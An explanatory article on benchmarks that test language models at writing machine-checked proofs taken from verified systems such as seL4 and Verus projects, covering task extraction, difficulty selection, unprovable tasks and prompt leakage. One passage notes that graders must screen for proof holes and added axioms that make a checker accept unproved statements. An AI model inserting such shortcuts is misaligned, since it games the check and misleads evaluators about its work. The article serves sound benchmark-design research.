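# Benchmarks of machine-written proofs drawn from verified software, and how leakage and unfair evaluation distort them

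## What a verified project contains and what a proof benchmark asks

Formal verification means writing a computer-checked proof that a program does what its designers require. Several substantial pieces of software have such proofs, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, the FSCQ file system, the CompCert C compiler and several newer systems written in the Rust programming language. Researchers now use these projects to measure how well large language models write proofs. They delete a proof, give the model the statement it proved, and run a proof checker that accepts or rejects the model's replacement. A benchmark is a collection of these tasks, and a model's score is the share of its proofs that the checker accepts.

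### Program, specification and proof

A verified project contains a program, a formal specification of what the program must do, and a proof that the program does it. The program is ordinary code in C, Rust or assembly language. For a single function, the specification usually consists of a precondition, which callers must ensure before the call, and a postcondition, which the function must ensure by the time it returns. *Preconditions (requires clauses)*, a page in the guide to the Rust verifier Verus, gives the example of a function that multiplies an 8-bit integer by eight. Because the integer can only hold values from −128 to 127, the precondition limits the argument to values from −16 to 15. The postcondition states that the result equals eight times the argument. Verus can check each function separately because callers can rely on its postcondition regardless of how it is implemented.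 Benchmark builders rely on this separation to give a model one function with only the specifications of the functions it calls.

A whole system needs a larger specification. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory, threads and access rights. Its developers wrote an abstract specification of all the behaviour that a user of the kernel can see. The central theorem, which Klein, Andronick and colleagues call functional correctness in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, is that the specification allows every behaviour of the C code. This rules out buffer overflows and code injection. Unlike testing, the theorem covers every input, but it rests on assumptions, mainly that the hardware behaves as the team modelled it.

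Engineers split proofs of this size into intermediate theorems, or helper lemmas, prove each one, and cite them in the proof of the larger result. The 849 proof tasks that Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) took from verified Rust systems for *VeruSAGE* have an average of 2.4 helper lemmas each, and 43 of them have ten or more. The seL4 data suggest why splitting helps. In each part that Klein and colleagues measured, the length of a lemma's proof grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions in its statement, excluding definitions the proof never uses. On that pattern, a lemma with half as many definitions needs a proof about a quarter as long.

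### Why the checker makes grading easy

Proofs of software are long and mostly tedious, so a program checks them instead of human referees. In many provers, users have to trust only a small part of that program. *s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this design, which goes back to an early prover called LCF. A compact kernel contains the basic rules of logic, and only the kernel can produce an object of the type "theorem". Developers can add any amount of automation, but each derivation still has to pass through the kernel. A bug in the automation can therefore make a proof attempt fail, but a false theorem would require a bug in the kernel. Isabelle, HOL Light, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) all follow this design.

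A benchmark can accept any proof that passes the checker, even if it differs from the reference proof in the original project. One small task from s2n-bignum-bench, which draws on a cryptographic library at Amazon Web Services, is to prove that "*p* or not *q*" equals "not (not *p* and *q*)" for all machine words *p* and *q*. The reference proof uses two commands. The first removes the "for all *p* and *q*", and the second proves the equation bit by bit. Rao and colleagues also print a proof that earns full marks without looking at individual bits. It rewrites the right-hand side with two library theorems, one about the negation of an "and" and one about double negation, until the two sides are identical.

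Graders have to screen for proof holes, which are placeholders that make a checker accept an unproved statement, and for new axioms that a model adds. Once those are excluded, proofs can be graded without human judgement, which is rare among tests of language models that involve long chains of reasoning.

### Tactic scripts and annotations

What the model has to write depends on the kind of prover. In an interactive prover such as Isabelle or HOL Light, the user starts with a goal, which is the statement to prove, and issues commands called tactics. Each tactic either proves the current goal or replaces it with simpler ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. The model must write the list of tactics, called a tactic script.

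He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, give an example from seL4's Isabelle proofs. seL4 keeps access rights in slots, as objects called capabilities. The theorem states that if the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist), then swapping the contents of two valid slots does not create any. The human proof has three lines:

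- The first applies `simp`, a general simplifier, to replace the name of the swap operation with its definition, a sequence of smaller operations that includes a write to each slot.
- The second repeats two tactics for as long as either makes progress. `wp` reasons backwards from the postcondition with the help of an earlier lemma about a single write, and `simp` cleans up the goals that result.
- The third, `done`, closes the proof.

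Very little of the argument is visible in this script because the reasoning is in the intermediate goals, which Isabelle shows only when somebody runs the commands. To write the second line, a person or a model needs the name of the right lemma and familiarity with how `wp`, a tactic the developers built for verifying software, behaves on kernel code.

A solver-based verifier such as Verus or Dafny turns the code and its specification into verification conditions, logical formulas whose truth implies that the program is correct, and passes them to an automatic solver (Z3 in Verus's case) rather than using a tactic script. The solver can often prove simple facts about integers and Boolean values unaided. Where it fails, the programmer adds annotations to the code: an assertion that supplies an intermediate fact, a call to a helper lemma, or a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on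 every pass through a loop. Verus's overview gives induction as an example of reasoning that the programmer must supply, since solvers usually cannot do it automatically. The annotations are removed before compilation, so they do not slow the program down.

An interactive prover stops at the command that failed and shows the goal it had reached, but when a solver fails to find a proof, the user may have to guess which fact was missing. Yang and colleagues list this extra diagnostic effort among the main differences between Verus and Lean tasks. Solver-based proofs also require more trust, because they depend on the translation into formulas and on all of Z3, with no small kernel to check the result.

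### A small task from start to finish

NRKernel is a verified page table, the part of an operating system that maps the addresses programs use to physical locations in memory. One of its functions, `MAX_PHYADDR`, takes the width of a physical address in bits and returns the largest address of that width. Yang and colleagues print a simplified version, which reads as follows, apart from the comments:

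```
pub fn MAX_PHYADDR(max_width: u64) -> (ret: u64)
    // precondition
    requires 32 <= max_width <= 52,
    // postcondition
    ensures ret < 0x10_0000_0000_0000,
{
    // annotation 1: the shifted value exceeds 1
    assert(1u64 << max_width > 1) by(bit_vector)
        requires 32 <= max_width <= 52;
    // annotation 2: the shifted value is at most 2^52
    assert(1u64 << max_width <= 0x10_0000_0000_0000) by(bit_vector)
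        requires 32 <= max_width <= 52;
    // the executable code
    (1u64 << max_width) - 1u64
}
```

Only the last line inside the braces does anything at run time. The expression `1u64 << max_width` shifts a binary 1 to the left by `max_width` places, which gives 2 to the power of `max_width`, and subtracting 1 gives the largest number with that many bits. The long constant is 2^52 in hexadecimal notation. Writing *w* for the width, Verus has to establish two things for every *w* from 32 to 52:

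1. 2^*w* − 1 does not fall below zero, which matters because the type `u64` has no negative values.
2. 2^*w* − 1 is less than 2^52, as the postcondition requires.

Both are obvious to anyone who knows what a shift does, but in its default mode Verus leaves the definitions of the bitwise operators out of what it gives the solver, so the shifted value is just an unknown 64-bit number. The words `by(bit_vector)` send an assertion to a special solver that, according to Verus' *assert … by(bit_vector)*, represents each number by its bits and each operation by a Boolean circuit. That solver has no access to the surrounding code, so both assertions repeat the range of `max_width` in a `requires` line, and Verus checks separately that the range holds at that point. The rest is ordinary arithmetic, since a shifted value above 1 cannot drop below zero when the program subtracts 1, and a value of at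 most 2^52 ends up below 2^52.

To turn the function into a proof task, a benchmark builder deletes only the two assertions. The function still compiles and returns correct answers, but Verus can no longer verify it. Based on its documentation, Verus should report two errors, a "possible arithmetic underflow/overflow" at the subtraction and an unproven postcondition. The model must add annotations until both errors disappear, without changing the executable line or the specification and without using `assume`, a Verus command that accepts a fact without proof. It doesn't have to reproduce the deleted lines, and a single assertion containing both bounds should also work.

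### Why benchmark builders want mature projects

Researchers can also write small programs and specifications for a benchmark. VerusBench, an earlier collection for Verus, has 150 of them. A mature project whose main theorems are fully proved and whose code is in real use has advantages that are hard to find elsewhere.

A proof benchmark first needs its statements to be true. A false theorem has no valid proof, so a model would be marked down for failing an impossible task. Atmosphere, a verified operating system in Rust, was still under development when Yang and colleagues obtained it, and the statements of five lemmas in a single file had to be corrected. A complete reference proof rules out this problem. In *VeriSoftBench*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) accepted a Lean theorem only if neither its proof nor the proof of any lemma it relied on contained a hole. They also used the reference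 proofs to gauge difficulty, measuring the length of each proof script and the number of definitions and lemmas it used from other files in the project.

Real projects are also more complicated than textbook exercises. A task in VeruSAGE-Bench, the collection by Yang and colleagues, averages 947 lines in its verified form, including 496 of specification and 50 of proof. A VerusBench task averages 32 lines, including 8 of specification and 10 of proof. Loops take up most of the proof effort in these small programs, but they are rare in VeruSAGE-Bench (0.08 per task against 1.6), where the difficulty lies in navigating a large specification and choosing among lemmas. Benchmarks from mathematics are a poor substitute for a different reason. Xin and colleagues point out that the problems in them mostly concern well-known objects already defined in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library,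 whereas a verified compiler or protocol has its own definitions, often built on one another across several files. In the Amazon library, a proof about a routine has to trace how a particular sequence of ARM or x86 instructions changes the registers and memory.

seL4 shows how much work such a project can hold. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, which is not much for an operating system. Its first verification took some 20 person-years, spread over four years, and produced over 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof, according to Klein and colleagues, who belong to the team behind it. That is at least twenty lines of proof for every line of code. (He and colleagues put the figure at over 100,000 lines, a looser lower bound.) The total later passed 600,000 as the team added security theorems, among them one on confidentiality. For comparison, the average entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs,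 a public library of Isabelle developments, had about 4,700 lines at that time. Klein and colleagues estimate that verification of this kind costs about five times as much as good conventional engineering, and they found that effort rose in proportion to the lines of proof. Hence the interest in having a machine write them.

The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009, despite more than 15 years of testing and deployment. Defects have appeared in unverified configurations and in parts of the kernel that the proofs assume to be correct. Few projects could give benchmark builders better evidence that their theorems are sound.

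Mature projects have a drawback for measuring language models, though, because their finished proofs are often public. seL4's code, specifications and proofs are all open source. The Amazon library is public too, as are the Rust systems behind VeruSAGE-Bench, now that Atmosphere has been released. The finished proof that assures a benchmark's builder that a task is solvable may also have been in the model's training data, or the model may be able to access it while it works. A model can then score well by proving, remembering or both, and the checker accepts the proof either way, since a remembered proof is as valid as a new one. Unfinished or unpublished projects reduce this risk, but the statements in an unfinished project aren't guaranteed to be true, and unpublished projects eventually become public.

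Most of the benchmarks in the table below are from 2025 and 2026, but FVEL and Selene are older. FVEL's test set has 1,077 theorems, according to He and colleagues, and Selene is a smaller selection of seL4 theorems with proofs of one to five steps. LLM4FSCQ applies the same idea to the FSCQ file system, in Rocq. NTP4VC, which Rao and colleagues list at 600 problems, draws on both kinds of prover. Its tasks are verification conditions from real systems code, and the model proves them in an interactive prover.

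| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Prover | Tasks | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVEL (test set) | seL4 kernel | Isabelle | 1,077 | 2024 |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | eight Rust systems, including NRKernel and Atmosphere | Verus | 849 | 2025 |
| s2n-bignum-bench | Amazon's s2n-bignum cryptographic library | HOL Light | 2,284 | 2026 |
| VeriSoftBench | 23 Lean verification projects | Lean 4 | 500 | 2026 |
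| NTP4VC | verification conditions from real systems code | several interactive provers | 600 | 2026 |

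## How proof tasks are cut out of a project

A proof in a real project relies on definitions, lemmas and tool versions spread over many files, so a benchmark builder cannot just copy a theorem into a prompt. The builder has to supply everything a proof might need without supplying the proof itself. Most benchmarks follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Fix one version of the project, usually a Git commit, and the version of the prover that goes with it.
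2. Build the project. This confirms that the checker accepts the authors' proofs in that setting.
3. List the candidates. In an interactive prover these are theorems. In Verus they are functions that contain proof annotations.
4. Discard theorems whose proofs rest on a hole, either directly or through a lemma, and theorems too easy to be worth testing.
5. Collect the dependencies, meaning the definitions, specifications and lemmas that the statement and its proof refer to.
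6. Delete the reference proof and put a hole in its place. The result is a stub. Builders usually hide the neighbouring proofs as well, so that the model has nothing to copy.
7. Compile the stub. An error at this point usually means that a definition or an import is missing.
8. Put the reference proof back into the stub and run the checker again, under the benchmark's own time limit. If the checker accepts it, the task has at least one valid answer.

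Each of the 23 repositories in VeriSoftBench uses its own version of Lean, so Xin and colleagues compile every answer with the version its repository expects. They also wanted to test Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic that requires one particular release of Mathlib. They had to change some tasks by hand to fit that release, which was slow enough that they stopped at 100 of the 500 tasks.

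### Collecting what a proof depends on

Benchmark builders who use Verus can get a proof's list of dependencies from the verifier. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) cut 849 tasks out of Rust systems this way for *VeruSAGE-Bench*. They first discarded by hand the functions that need no annotations and those that the projects' developers advised them to skip. They then ran Verus on each remaining function in log-all mode, which records every piece of code used in the proof. From this log they produced a single Rust file containing the function, its annotations, and all the definitions, specifications and helper lemmas it relies on. They verified this file with Verus before deleting anything.

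The team makes each task by removing all the proof annotations, including the proofs of the helper lemmas, and marking every other function in the file so that Verus assumes its specification. The statements of the lemmas stay, except in a harder variant. Verus checks functions separately, so the task poses essentially the same problem as the original project. Average file length ranges from 84 lines for tasks from the temporal logic library of Anvil, a framework for verifying the controllers that manage computer clusters, to 4,016 lines for tasks from Anvil's controller. The method should work on any project that builds with Verus, although the team left out two advanced features of the language, which affected the tasks from a memory allocator and a replication library.

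HOL Light has a different starting point, because its proof scripts are ordinary programs in the language OCaml. To build s2n-bignum-bench, Rao and colleagues copy the OCaml modules that a proof file loads into the file itself, then search for definitions of the form `let THM = prove(goal, proof)`. Each match becomes two files:

- `query.txt` contains the goal.
- `setup.ml` recreates the HOL Light session in which the authors proved it, with the necessary definitions and earlier theorems.

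The setup file has `CHEAT_TAC`, HOL Light's proof hole, in place of the original proofs, so the model can't see them and HOL Light doesn't have to rerun them. The holes are harmless because the authors had already proved these theorems. A theorem name can occur in several files, or several times in one file, so each of the 2,284 tasks has an identifier made from the processor, the file, the theorem and a counter, such as `arm.bignum_montsqr_p256.lemma1.0`.

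In VeriSoftBench, Xin and colleagues leave each theorem in its Lean repository instead of moving it to a separate file, replace the proof with `sorry`, and require that the file still compile. To grade an answer, they insert it into the original file and give Lean up to 300 seconds. They work out the theorem's dependencies only to choose which text to put in the prompt. That text would not usually compile on its own, because it includes every definition that another definition needs but not every lemma that another lemma needs. On average, a theorem refers directly to 11.6 items from other files in its project, and the total rises to 37.9 when indirect dependencies are included.

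### Making proved formulas hard again

The tasks in NTP4VC are verification conditions, which a verifier normally passes straight to its solvers. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) takes them from two established tools, Frama-C and Why3. Frama-C reads C code with specifications and annotations in its comments and passes the result to Why3, which generates the conditions and calls automatic provers. The team changed Why3 to write out each condition as a syntax tree, then translated the trees into Isabelle, Lean and Rocq, so every problem exists in all three. The translation uses about 800 handwritten rules for each language, some of which only make the result look more natural, for example by turning operations on integers into operations on natural numbers.

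Conditions from a finished project would make a poor test, because automatic provers have already proved them. They could do so because programmers had added annotations until the provers succeeded. Xu and colleagues therefore erase three kinds of annotation: assertions, lemmas, and instructions to apply a particular lemma. The reason this makes a problem harder without making it false is a short piece of logic. Suppose the program gives some assumptions *H*, the programmer needs to establish *Q*, and an assertion *A* stands in between. Why3 then generates two conditions:

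- *H* implies *A*.
- *H* and *A* together imply *Q*.

When a program asserts an intermediate fact *A* between the hypotheses *H* and the goal *Q*, Why3 generates two conditions, that *H* implies *A* and that *H* and *A* together imply *Q*. Each may be easy to prove. If the assertion is removed, Why3 generates only one condition, that *H* implies *Q*. This follows from the other two, so it is still true, but a prover now has to discover *A* or find another proof. On the example programs that come with Why3, removing such assertions reduced the share of conditions that Why3's strongest automatic strategy could prove, from about 99% to about 62%.

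Half of NTP4VC's 600 tasks come from C code in real projects, such as the Linux kernel and Contiki, an operating system for small devices. The other 300 come from a public gallery of short verified programs in Why3's own language, such as sorting routines, balanced trees and entries to verification competitions. Xu and colleagues call these programs pearls and included them because difficult algorithms are rare in industrial code. A single overall score therefore mixes results on systems software with results on textbook algorithms.

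### One file or the whole repository

Speed is one reason to take a theorem out of its project. Isabelle grons files into sessions and stores the checked results of each, so changing one proof can mean rebuilding a whole session. *Selene* (Zhang, Lu and Duan, 2024), the first benchmark to draw on the seL4 kernel's proofs, reports that this takes tens of minutes per lemma in seL4. Its solution, called lemma isolation, splits the session into one part with everything the lemma depends on and another with only the lemma. Isabelle checks the first part once and the second part for each new attempt. This cut the checking time to about a third.

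Packing also removes the search for relevant code. An engineer who has to prove a new function in a large project must first find out which of its many definitions and lemmas matter, but a model working on a packed VeruSAGE-Bench file does not. Yang and colleagues defend this as a way to isolate the skill of writing proofs. They argue that finding the code a function depends on is routine navigation that a tool can do automatically, and that once the file contains every necessary definition, any failure must be a failure to write the proof.

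The argument works well for definitions, which a tool can trace from the theorem statement, but it is weaker for helper lemmas. The log can list the right lemmas only because a finished proof already calls them, and no such log exists for a function that nobody has verified yet. In 460 of the 849 tasks, the reference proof uses at least one helper lemma, so the file gives the model a short list of intermediate results known to be useful. A good score on packed tasks shows that a model can use the right lemmas when it has them, but it is weaker evidence that the model could find them in a project or think of them itself.

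Zhong and Si (2025), in *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models*, keep the search for lemmas in the task. Their benchmark, RVBench, has 755 tasks from four Verus projects: VeriSMo (a security module for virtual machines), Anvil, the key-value store IronKV, and Vest, a library for reading and writing binary data. They mask the proof lines of a function, insert the model's version back into the project, and compile. In 673 of the tasks, the reference proof calls at least one other proof function, so a model, or the software around it, has to find suitable lemmas among 3,464 functions. Because the check runs inside the project, Verus also verifies any other code that the new version affects.

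Dalek Bench lies between the two designs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) builds it from a Lean verification of curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography. For that verification, a tool called Aeneas had already translated the Rust code into Lean, except for some features it could not handle reliably, such as iterator-heavy code. Tan's extractor lists the theorems, records their dependencies, discards theorems that rest on an unproved statement, and writes out each of 190 tasks as a small Lean project with its own copy of the relevant part of the repository. The definitions stay in their original modules, so the model still has to search for them, but through much less code.

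Dalek Bench treats helper lemmas very differently from VeruSAGE-Bench. It gives the model the statements of selected helpers, which outline how the original proof was broken up, but requires the model to prove all of them as well as the main theorem. The benchmark has 4,933 of these helper goals. Forty-one tasks have none, the median task has ten, and the largest has 179. A model must therefore complete 180 proofs to pass the largest task, which counts the same in the pass rate as a task with one proof. Because of this, Tan recommends reporting results by type of task as well as overall.

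These choices affect even which tasks a builder finds, so two benchmarks can draw quite different collections from the same project. RVBench and VeruSAGE-Bench share three source projects. From IronKV, RVBench has 129 tasks and VeruSAGE-Bench has 118. From Anvil, they have 29 and 167, because RVBench uses only the executable controllers and VeruSAGE-Bench also includes the logic library. From Vest, they have 214 and 22, and neither paper explains the gap. The teams may have used different versions, or disagreed about which functions were trivial.

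### How selection sets the difficulty

A builder largely decides how hard a benchmark is by choosing which tasks to discard. Rao and colleagues report no filter for difficulty. Their collection includes both the easy equation about *p* and *q* from the previous section and theorems about complete cryptographic routines whose reference proofs take hours to run in HOL Light. They sort the tasks into four categories: 859 theorems stating that a whole routine is correct, 552 about program states, 311 about bit vectors, and 562 others. In their better run, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 121 tasks, or 5.3%, but none of the whole-routine theorems. If the benchmark had left out that category, the same run would have scored 8.5%.

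RVBench discards only the tasks that Verus can verify without annotations. Of the 460 functions in VeriSMo that contained proof lines, 77 did not need them. If these tasks counted toward the score, a model would get credit for returning the stub unchanged.

VeriSoftBench has a stricter rule that excludes any theorem provable by standard automation alone, including `simp`, the arithmetic tactic `omega` and the general-purpose tactic `grind`. It also requires each theorem to mention at least one definition from its own repository. Xin and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's correct proofs for this benchmark with its correct proofs for Verina, a collection of small Lean programs. A single call to an automatic tactic was the entire proof in 13% of the Verina proofs and, as one would expect from the rule, in none of the VeriSoftBench proofs.

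The number of theorems removed as trivial depends on which automation the builder tries. Isabelle's basic automatic methods proved 5.9% of the seL4 theorems that He and colleagues used for evaluation. Sledgehammer, which searches the library for useful facts and passes the goal to several external provers, proved 40.3%. A builder who screened seL4 with Sledgehammer would therefore discard nearly seven times as many theorems as one who used the basic methods, though both could fairly claim to have removed the trivial ones.

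Xu and colleagues went furthest by choosing the success rate of automatic provers in advance. They call a condition hard if Why3's strongest strategy, which combines five provers, fails to prove it in ten minutes on a 12-core machine. From more than 7,500 conditions they kept about 1,200 hard ones, partly by favouring the gallery programs that had the most hard conditions. They then added about 350 easy ones, and three experts cut the candidates to 600. They aimed for the automatic strategy to prove 20% to 25% of the set, and it proves 22%. Sledgehammer proves 18% of the Isabelle versions, but that figure mostly reflects how many easy conditions the team included, so it is not an estimate of how often automatic provers succeed on verification conditions in general.

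Selene selected by length. Zhang and colleagues excluded every lemma whose proof ran over 20 lines, along with lemmas inside certain Isabelle structures (contexts and locales) that did not work with lemma isolation. That left 5,464 lemmas, from which they drew samples by length. He and colleagues describe Selene's proofs as one to five steps long, but the longest have 20 lines. The short ones do dominate the results, however. On its first attempt GPT-4 proved:

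- 58 of 139 lemmas whose reference proof has one line;
- 8 of 104 with two to six lines;
- none of 59 with seven to twenty lines;
- 4 of 38 written in a style that spells out the intermediate goals.

The total is 70 successes out of 340, or 21%, and more than four fifths of them are one-line proofs. The score would have dropped sharply if the sample had contained fewer one-line proofs, and it would probably have been lower still if the sample had included proofs longer than 20 lines.

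For VeriSoftBench, by contrast, Xin and colleagues deliberately favoured theorems with long chains of dependencies, in which one definition rests on another, which rests on a third. In about half of the tasks, the longest chain has at least five links. Of the features they measured, the length of this chain correlated most strongly with failure (its rank correlation with success was −0.36). They chose these tasks because other benchmarks already cover shallow ones. The score therefore reflects performance on difficult Lean verification work, not on a typical theorem from the 23 repositories.

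The number of tasks from each project matters too. Projects differ greatly in size, and a large one can supply much of a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Largest source | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVBench | 755 | VeriSMo (383) | 51% |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | 849 | NRKernel (204) | 24% |
| VeriSoftBench | 500 | ArkLib and lean-mlir together (119) | 24% |
| NTP4VC | 600 | Linux kernel library functions (85) | 14% |

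VeriSMo therefore has about half the weight in an overall RVBench score. In VeruSAGE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a general coding agent proved 81% of all tasks. It proved 74% of the 204 tasks from NRKernel but only 37% of the 63 from Anvil's controller. If NRKernel had supplied 63 tasks and Anvil's controller 204, with the same success rate on each, the overall score would have been about 75%, even though the model would have been no worse at writing proofs.

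Xin and colleagues used sampling to limit the share of tasks from their largest projects. They kept a median of 8.6% of the eligible theorems in each repository, but only 0.2% of those in lean-mlir, which would otherwise have had a much bigger share. The two largest projects, ArkLib and lean-mlir, still lower the overall score. When Gemini 3 Pro received the relevant definitions and lemmas in its prompt, it proved 17.6% of the tasks from these two projects and 47.6% of those from the other 21 repositories, for an overall score of 41.0%. The same model would get three different scores on a uniform sample, an equal number of tasks from each repository and the mixture they chose, and none of these is obviously correct. Publishing results by project solves this problem by letting readers see how much of a score comes from the mixture.

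### Tasks with no valid answer

Extraction can turn a true theorem into a false one. Many theorems depend on assumptions that appear earlier in the proof file, for instance that a pointer is valid or that a number is positive. If the extractor copies the theorem but misses the assumption, the stub may still compile, because a false statement can be well-formed. Missing lemmas and wrong settings cause a milder problem, where the theorem is still true but the task lacks what a reasonable proof would need.

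Replaying the reference proof (step 8 above) catches faults like these. If an assumption is missing, the proof will normally fail where it uses that assumption. Selene sampled 405 lemmas, isolated each one, and reran its original proof. Isabelle rejected 45 of them, or 11%. The paper lists as likely causes a crude parser that recognised the end of a proof by keywords, errors in copied configuration files, and the complexity of seL4's build. Among the lemmas with the longest proofs, one in five failed, compared with one in ten of those with one-line proofs. Discarding the faulty tasks was right, but it also made the benchmark slightly easier.

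Rao and colleagues replayed all 2,284 reference proofs three times with the software that later grades the models, and every one succeeded. The replays also helped them set time limits. Some proofs finish in milliseconds and others need hours, so a single limit would either reject valid proofs, making some tasks impossible, or waste hours on hopeless ones. Each task's limit is therefore a multiple of the time its reference proof took, with a minimum of two minutes and a maximum of three hours.

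A failed search can also suggest that a task is faulty. He and colleagues built a system that writes Isabelle proofs one step at a time, and they examined the 241 theorems in their validation set that it could not prove. During its searches, the system ran QuickCheck, a tool that tries out values in a goal to find any that make it false. For 23 of these theorems (9.5%), QuickCheck found a genuine counterexample somewhere in the search. They conclude that these tasks are probably unprovable, typically because the benchmark's builders lost an essential assumption when they split up the seL4 scripts, and they attribute the failures to the benchmark rather than their system.

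That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A counterexample to the original theorem would show that the theorem is unprovable, but a counterexample to a later goal may only mean that the system chose a bad proof step. For example, an attempt to prove "*A* or *B*" by proving *A* will fail if *A* is false, even if *B* is true and the theorem holds. In an example from He and colleagues, a theorem about overflow in signed arithmetic, the system found counterexamples to 52.3% of the distinct intermediate states it had reached and still went on to prove the theorem. They do not report how many of the 23 counterexamples concerned the starting goal. Replaying the 23 reference proofs in the extracted setting would give a clearer answer, since any theorem whose proof is accepted there is provable.

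In any case, removing all 23 theorems would raise the success rate on the validation set by less than two percentage points. A larger adjustment, and one that is easier to miss, comes from dropping tasks that no longer work. He and colleagues report that their system proved 2,167 theorems, or 77.6% of those "still valid", which implies a total of about 2,790. The three evaluation sets of the seL4 dataset they used originally had 3,044. Dropping broken tasks is reasonable, but including the roughly 250 missing theorems would lower the score to 71%. The paper also counts 692 unsolved theorems, which implies a third total of 2,859. Comparing this result with earlier work on the same dataset requires knowing which theorems each team counted.

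Replaying the reference proof works only if the proof still fits the task, and it often does not after the task has been altered. Yang and colleagues met this problem in the variant of their benchmark that leaves out helper lemmas. Some of the lemmas contain axioms that nobody can prove, so removing one of these lemmas by mistake makes a task impossible.

NTP4VC deliberately alters the conditions it takes from a project. Xu and colleagues erase assertions, which leaves conditions that Why3 never had to prove in the original. There is also no old proof to adapt, because Why3 records only which automatic prover succeeded, not the steps it took. By the logical argument given earlier, erasing annotations should not make a true condition false. However, a bug in Frama-C, Why3 or the team's own 2,400 translation rules could change the meaning of a formula when it is translated for Isabelle, Lean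 or Rocq. Experts who had not written the rules reviewed them, and the team checked the syntax of the output and examined each selected condition as far as they could. They still warn that they cannot guarantee that every task is provable.

The only way to be sure that a task can be proved is to have a proof in the target prover, and few tasks have one. Automatic tools proved 114 of the 600 conditions in Isabelle or Rocq, and no language model tested solved more than 12% in any prover, even with eight attempts at each condition. Most of the conditions probably still have no known proof in any of the three languages. Some of these are difficult and others may be impossible, but nobody can yet tell how many of each there are, so the highest possible score on NTP4VC is unknown.

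## What the model may see while it works

Even a task with a valid answer is a poor test if the model can look the answer up. Prompt leakage occurs when the model can read a reference proof, or strong hints about it, while it works, for example in its prompt, in its working directory or on a web page it opens. It differs from contamination, where the test material was already in the training data. Benchmark builders can prevent leakage by controlling what the model reads during the test, but they usually can't control what it was trained on.

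Some context is legitimate. Nobody could prove a theorem about seL4's capability slots without knowing how the project defines a slot. Beyond such definitions, a builder has to decide how much of the original argument the model may see. The following materials run roughly from the least revealing to the most:

1. Definitions and specifications that the theorem refers to. The statement has no meaning without them.
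2. Statements of helper lemmas. A lemma from a general library gives away little, but one that the authors wrote for this particular proof is a step in it.
3. Proofs of neighbouring theorems. These show which tactics work on the project's definitions, and sometimes a small change turns one of them into a proof of the target.
4. Later parts of the file. Authors often follow a theorem with corollaries and variants, whose proofs they may have adapted from the reference proof.
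5. Part of the reference proof, which shows the strategy and leaves only gaps to fill.
6. The open internet, where a public project's complete proofs are available to anyone who searches for them.

The order is approximate, because a near-copy of the target elsewhere in the file can reveal more than a fragment of the reference proof does.

### Why a list of relevant lemmas is a hint

A large project has too many lemmas to fit in a prompt, so benchmark builders often include only the ones that the reference proof uses. This list spares the model a search, but it also gives away part of the proof's outline. For example, the human proof of the seL4 theorem about swapping two capabilities relies on an earlier lemma about a single write to a slot. Giving a model only this lemma can reveal that the proof should break the swap into separate writes and that it needs no other lemma.

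Xin and colleagues measured the effect in VeriSoftBench by running each model under two conditions. In the curated condition, the prompt contains the definitions and lemmas that the reference proof uses directly from other files, along with any definitions these depend on. In the full-repository condition, the prompt contains the definitions and lemma statements from every file. Both conditions leave out the proofs. Xin and colleagues call the curated condition "oracle-like" and use it to separate skill at using the right facts from skill at finding them.

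| Model | Curated context | Full repository |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

The list therefore raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate by about six percentage points. An appendix to the paper gives slightly different rates, 40.4% and 35.8%, a gap of 4.6 points. Even with the list, the best model failed on 59% of the tasks, so finding lemmas is only part of the difficulty.

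The gap probably understates the value of the list, because the full-repository condition contains some of the same help. For 119 of the 500 tasks, the repository is too large for the models' context windows, so the harness first inserts everything on the curated list, then fills the remaining space with other declarations. The model has to pick out the useful lemmas, but they are always there, whereas a search tool working on an unproved theorem would sometimes miss one.

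Extra context can also help a model, which would narrow the gap. Xin and colleagues give the example of two theorems, `soundness_to_u32` and `soundness_to_u64`. The reference proof of `soundness_to_u32` doesn't use `soundness_to_u64`, so the curated prompt omits it. They write that in the full-repository condition, the proof of the 64-bit theorem can serve as a pattern for the 32-bit version. This is hard to reconcile with their rule that prompts contain only the statements of other lemmas. The prompts would show whether some proofs got through the filter, which would be prompt leakage, or whether the model saw only the 64-bit statement, in which case the example describes a hint it never received.

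Their other evidence that extra context helps is weak. In one repository, pcf-lean, the success rate was 71.4% with the full repository and 57.1% with the curated list. But pcf-lean has only seven tasks, so the difference is one theorem.

Lemmas from the theorem's own file had a much larger effect. Both standard conditions leave these out, even when the reference proof uses them. On the 100 tasks that Xin and colleagues adapted for the Aristotle prover, Gemini 3 Pro proved 65% when it could see the statements of all earlier lemmas in the file, and 41% without them, under the standard full-repository rules. This 24-point difference is about four times the effect of curating lemmas from other files. One likely reason is that authors tend to put the lemmas they write for a theorem just above it.

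### Taking the helper lemmas away

VeruSAGE-Bench tests this more directly. Yang and colleagues made a harder variant of its 460 tasks with helper lemmas by removing the lemma statements, so the model has to work out the intermediate steps itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 71% to 57%, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 dropped only from 92% to 87%. Supplying the lemma statements had therefore made the gap between the two models look smaller, at 21 points instead of 30.

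Judging by the per-project figures, nearly all of Opus 4.5's small net loss of about 24 tasks came from one project, Anvil's controller. The model proved 83% of that project's 63 normal tasks with the lemmas, but only 41% of the 58 tasks given without them. On the other projects' 402 tasks without lemmas, it still proved about 93%. Sonnet 4.5 did even worse on the controller (19%), but most of its losses came from other projects.

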